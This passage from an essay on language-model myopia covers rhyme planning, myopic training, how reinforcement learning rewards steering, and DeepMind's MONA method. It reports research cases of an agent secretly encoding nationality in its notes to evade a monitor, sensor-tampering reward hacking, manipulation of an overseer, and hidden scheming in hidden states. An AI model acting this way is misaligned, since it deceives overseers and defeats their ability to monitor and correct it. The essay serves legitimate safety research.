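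Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) makes a similar argument about separate training examples. Suppose a model could make a later question easier by answering an earlier one slightly wrongly. Training would still penalize the wrong answer. Training on the later question would strengthen whatever took advantage of the easier question, but not specifically whatever had made it easier. Demski describes the essay as very rough intuitions. The argument also doesn't cover hidden states within one text, where attention connects later losses to earlier computation.

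These arguments concern what training rewards. A model could still learn a preference that its training never specifically rewarded, so they don't prove that language models are indifferent to later tokens. Researchers could check this by comparing the probabilities a base model gives to different openings with how often poets use them. If the model consistently gave too much probability to openings with easy rhymes, that would be evidence of steering. The couplet experiments weren't designed to measure this.

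### From the text to the world

A plan to write "rabbit" can be complete when the line ends. To carry it out, the model has to represent the rhyme and have a way to reach it, but it doesn't need any goal about the reader, the developers or its own future. Rhyme planning is therefore very little evidence that a model cares about its effects on the world.

Ordinary next-token training doesn't directly reward a model for the consequences of its predictions, because the text already exists and the predictions can't change it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this consequence-blindness. A consequence-blind model can still produce harmful output, because a model that accurately predicts a power-seeking character will write power-seeking actions for that character. The assumption that predictions can't affect the training text is also less secure when that text includes writing by the model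 or others like it. The post says it is unclear how this affects what a model learns.

Hubinger and colleagues have another reason to expect less deception from predictors. They think deceptive alignment is more likely when the intended goal is complicated, such as "satisfy human preferences". Predicting text is a simpler goal for a model that already understands the world well. Rhyme planning doesn't affect this argument.

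Lookahead is relevant to a danger described in proposals to build short-sighted AI. People plan for the long term, so a model has to develop machinery for long-term optimisation to predict them. Further training could then repurpose that machinery for a goal of the model's own. Rhyme planning may be a small example of such machinery, since a model can acquire it by learning to predict poets. But the mechanisms researchers have found so far look specialised. In Qwen-3, for instance, choosing an article and preparing a rhyme use different mechanisms. Separate skills would probably be harder to redirect than a general planner, though larger models may be different.

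### Removing the reward for preparation

Developers could try to enforce per-token computation by removing the cross-position terms from training, as Wu and colleagues did in their experiments. This might make the model easier to interpret. In an ordinary model, a feature may be useful only at positions after the one where it appears, so researchers have to search later positions to find its purpose. Without the cross-position terms, they could start by assuming that the model learned each feature because it helped predict the next token at some position. A reader of *How LLMs are and are not myopic* also expects the constraint to aid interpretability, because the advance computation in transformers is "indirect, limited, and strange".

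The benefit for safety is less clear. Myopic training still rewards any lookahead that improves the next prediction, and shared weights could produce rhyme features at the newline. So anyone monitoring the model couldn't assume its hidden states contained no plans.

A model that can't prepare silently might have to write down more of its reasoning, which would make it easier to monitor. That is a guess, and the restriction could instead make the model worse at difficult tasks, as it did at multiplication.

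Myopia also seems to hurt performance more in larger models, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiments. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, on four ordinary and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each design. Myopia did little harm to performance at the smallest size and more as the models grew. The post gives no figures and warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence, but they agree with Wu and colleagues' result. If the trend continues, myopia would hurt performance most in the most capable models, where deception would also be most dangerous.

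### How reinforcement learning changes the premise

The case for treating a language model as a myopic predictor is strongest before reinforcement learning. Next-token training asks what a writer would have put next, whereas reinforcement learning scores the model's whole response. In the simplest version, the update follows the gradient

∇*J* = E[*R* × Σ ∇ log P(*x*(*t*) | earlier tokens)]

where *R* is the score for the response, *x*(*t*) is the token at position *t*, and the sum covers every token the model wrote. The same score multiplies the update for every token. If *R* depends on the rhyme, a good rhyme at the end also makes the opening words more likely.

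The example with two openings now comes out differently. Suppose the model finds a good rhyme 95% of the time after the easy opening and 55% of the time after the hard one. Using each opening half the time gives an average success rate of 75%. Using the easy opening 90% of the time gives

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91

Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards the easy opening, even if poets use both openings equally often. It directly rewards choosing a word for its effect on later words, which next-token training penalised. Removing the cross-position terms wouldn't prevent this, because those terms govern how later predictions shape earlier hidden states, while the final score directly changes the probability of the opening word.

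How short-sighted a model remains depends on what its training score covers. If the score covers only the couplet, training rewards the model for preparing for the rhyme but does not directly reward it for influencing what happens after the response. An AI agent that edits files or deals with customers may instead be scored on the results of its actions, and training then rewards it for affecting the world.

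Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily erase everything the model learned as a predictor. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such training may work partly like a prompt, selecting among the kinds of text the model could already predict. They are uncertain whether this description still fits models trained on human feedback.

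### Rewarding approved steps instead of later outcomes

*MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to keep some myopia in reinforcement learning. The method, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent learns a series of actions that earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner, one of the researchers behind the method, describes it as optimising each action myopically according to a human's sense of whether such actions are generally good.

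Suppose an episode has *T* steps, with a reward *r*(*t*) at each. Leaving out any discount for later rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action at step *t* according to

*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)

MONA uses only

*r*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)

where *a*(*t*) is an overseer's judgement of that step. The overseer can consider what the step is likely to lead to, so the agent can still learn useful preparation. But if the step turns out to raise a later reward in a way the overseer didn't foresee, training doesn't strengthen it.

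In one experiment, a language-model agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed loan applications in two steps. In the simulation, the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed. A monitor checked the agent's notes for references to nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to secretly encode nationality in its notes and use it in the final decision.

MONA can prevent this because it judges the notes separately from the final decision. Suppose the decision earns an average reward of 0.6 after ordinary notes and 0.8 after coded ones. Ordinary training credits the extra 0.2 to the notes as well as the decision, so it reinforces the code. Under MONA, an overseer who doesn't recognise the code has no reason to prefer the coded notes, so the code gains no advantage.

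Another experiment placed an agent in a small grid world where it could interfere with the sensors that determined its reward. *MONA* reports that the method can prevent reward hacking that ordinary training causes, even when nobody can detect the hacking. This is useful because people may be unable to recognise the strategies of more capable systems. But the language-model tasks had only two steps and the longer task was a toy problem, so the experiments give little evidence of how well MONA would work on long projects.

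The main objection to MONA is that the overseer has to supply the foresight. A program can learn Go by winning games, without anyone explaining why each move is good. Under MONA, someone would have to recognise a good move before seeing the result. An agent trained this way may miss strategies that its overseer wouldn't have thought of, including good ones.

Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the approval for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and define a new reward

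*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − *γ* max *M*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *s*′ is the next situation, *γ* is the weight given to later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. An ordinary agent that maximises *R* over the long term values each action at exactly *M*(*s*, *a*), so it makes the same choices as a myopic agent that maximises approval. If the overseer's approval perfectly reflected long-term reward, the myopic agent would learn the same long-term strategy, including any reward hacking. MONA's protection comes from the difference between the two, since the overseer doesn't approve of steps whose only benefit is one they can't see or wouldn't endorse.

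An agent could also manipulate its overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an agent plans a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda while judging the plan may find it persuasive and approve. One who doesn't read it will be worse at predicting the novel's effects. Giving the overseer less information makes manipulation harder but also makes the feedback less useful.

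MONA allows a model to look ahead. Each step in the loan task is many tokens of text, and the model can plan freely within it. The model may even need to look ahead to work out what a far-sighted overseer would approve. A model that planned every rhyme in advance would be compatible with MONA, provided training didn't reward its current step for later gains the overseer hadn't endorsed.

### Plans that a monitor can't read

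Lookahead is a more immediate problem for people who monitor models by reading their output, because of the hidden scheming that Hanna and Ameisen warn about.

The planning found in models with up to 14 billion parameters is far too weak for scheming in hidden states. Even Qwen-3 14B showed little sign of preparing a rhyme more than a few words ahead. To scheme this way, a model would have to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, work out how they would react, and coordinate its actions over a much longer stretch of text. The article and couplet experiments tested for one later word or sound, not for a plan with several successive steps.

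Latent planning is still worth monitoring, because it became stronger with model size in the Qwen-3 experiments, and 14 billion parameters is small by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The Qwen-3 results can't show how far ahead models that large plan, or whether they use one mechanism for many kinds of plan.

Researchers could repeat the article and couplet tests on each new generation of models, and add tasks in which an early action matters only many steps later. It would be worrying if a hidden representation of some later outcome changed what the model does now, and neither the task nor the model's written reasoning accounted for it. Finding a later word in the model's internal state wouldn't be cause for alarm, since most such words, like "rabbit", are harmless.
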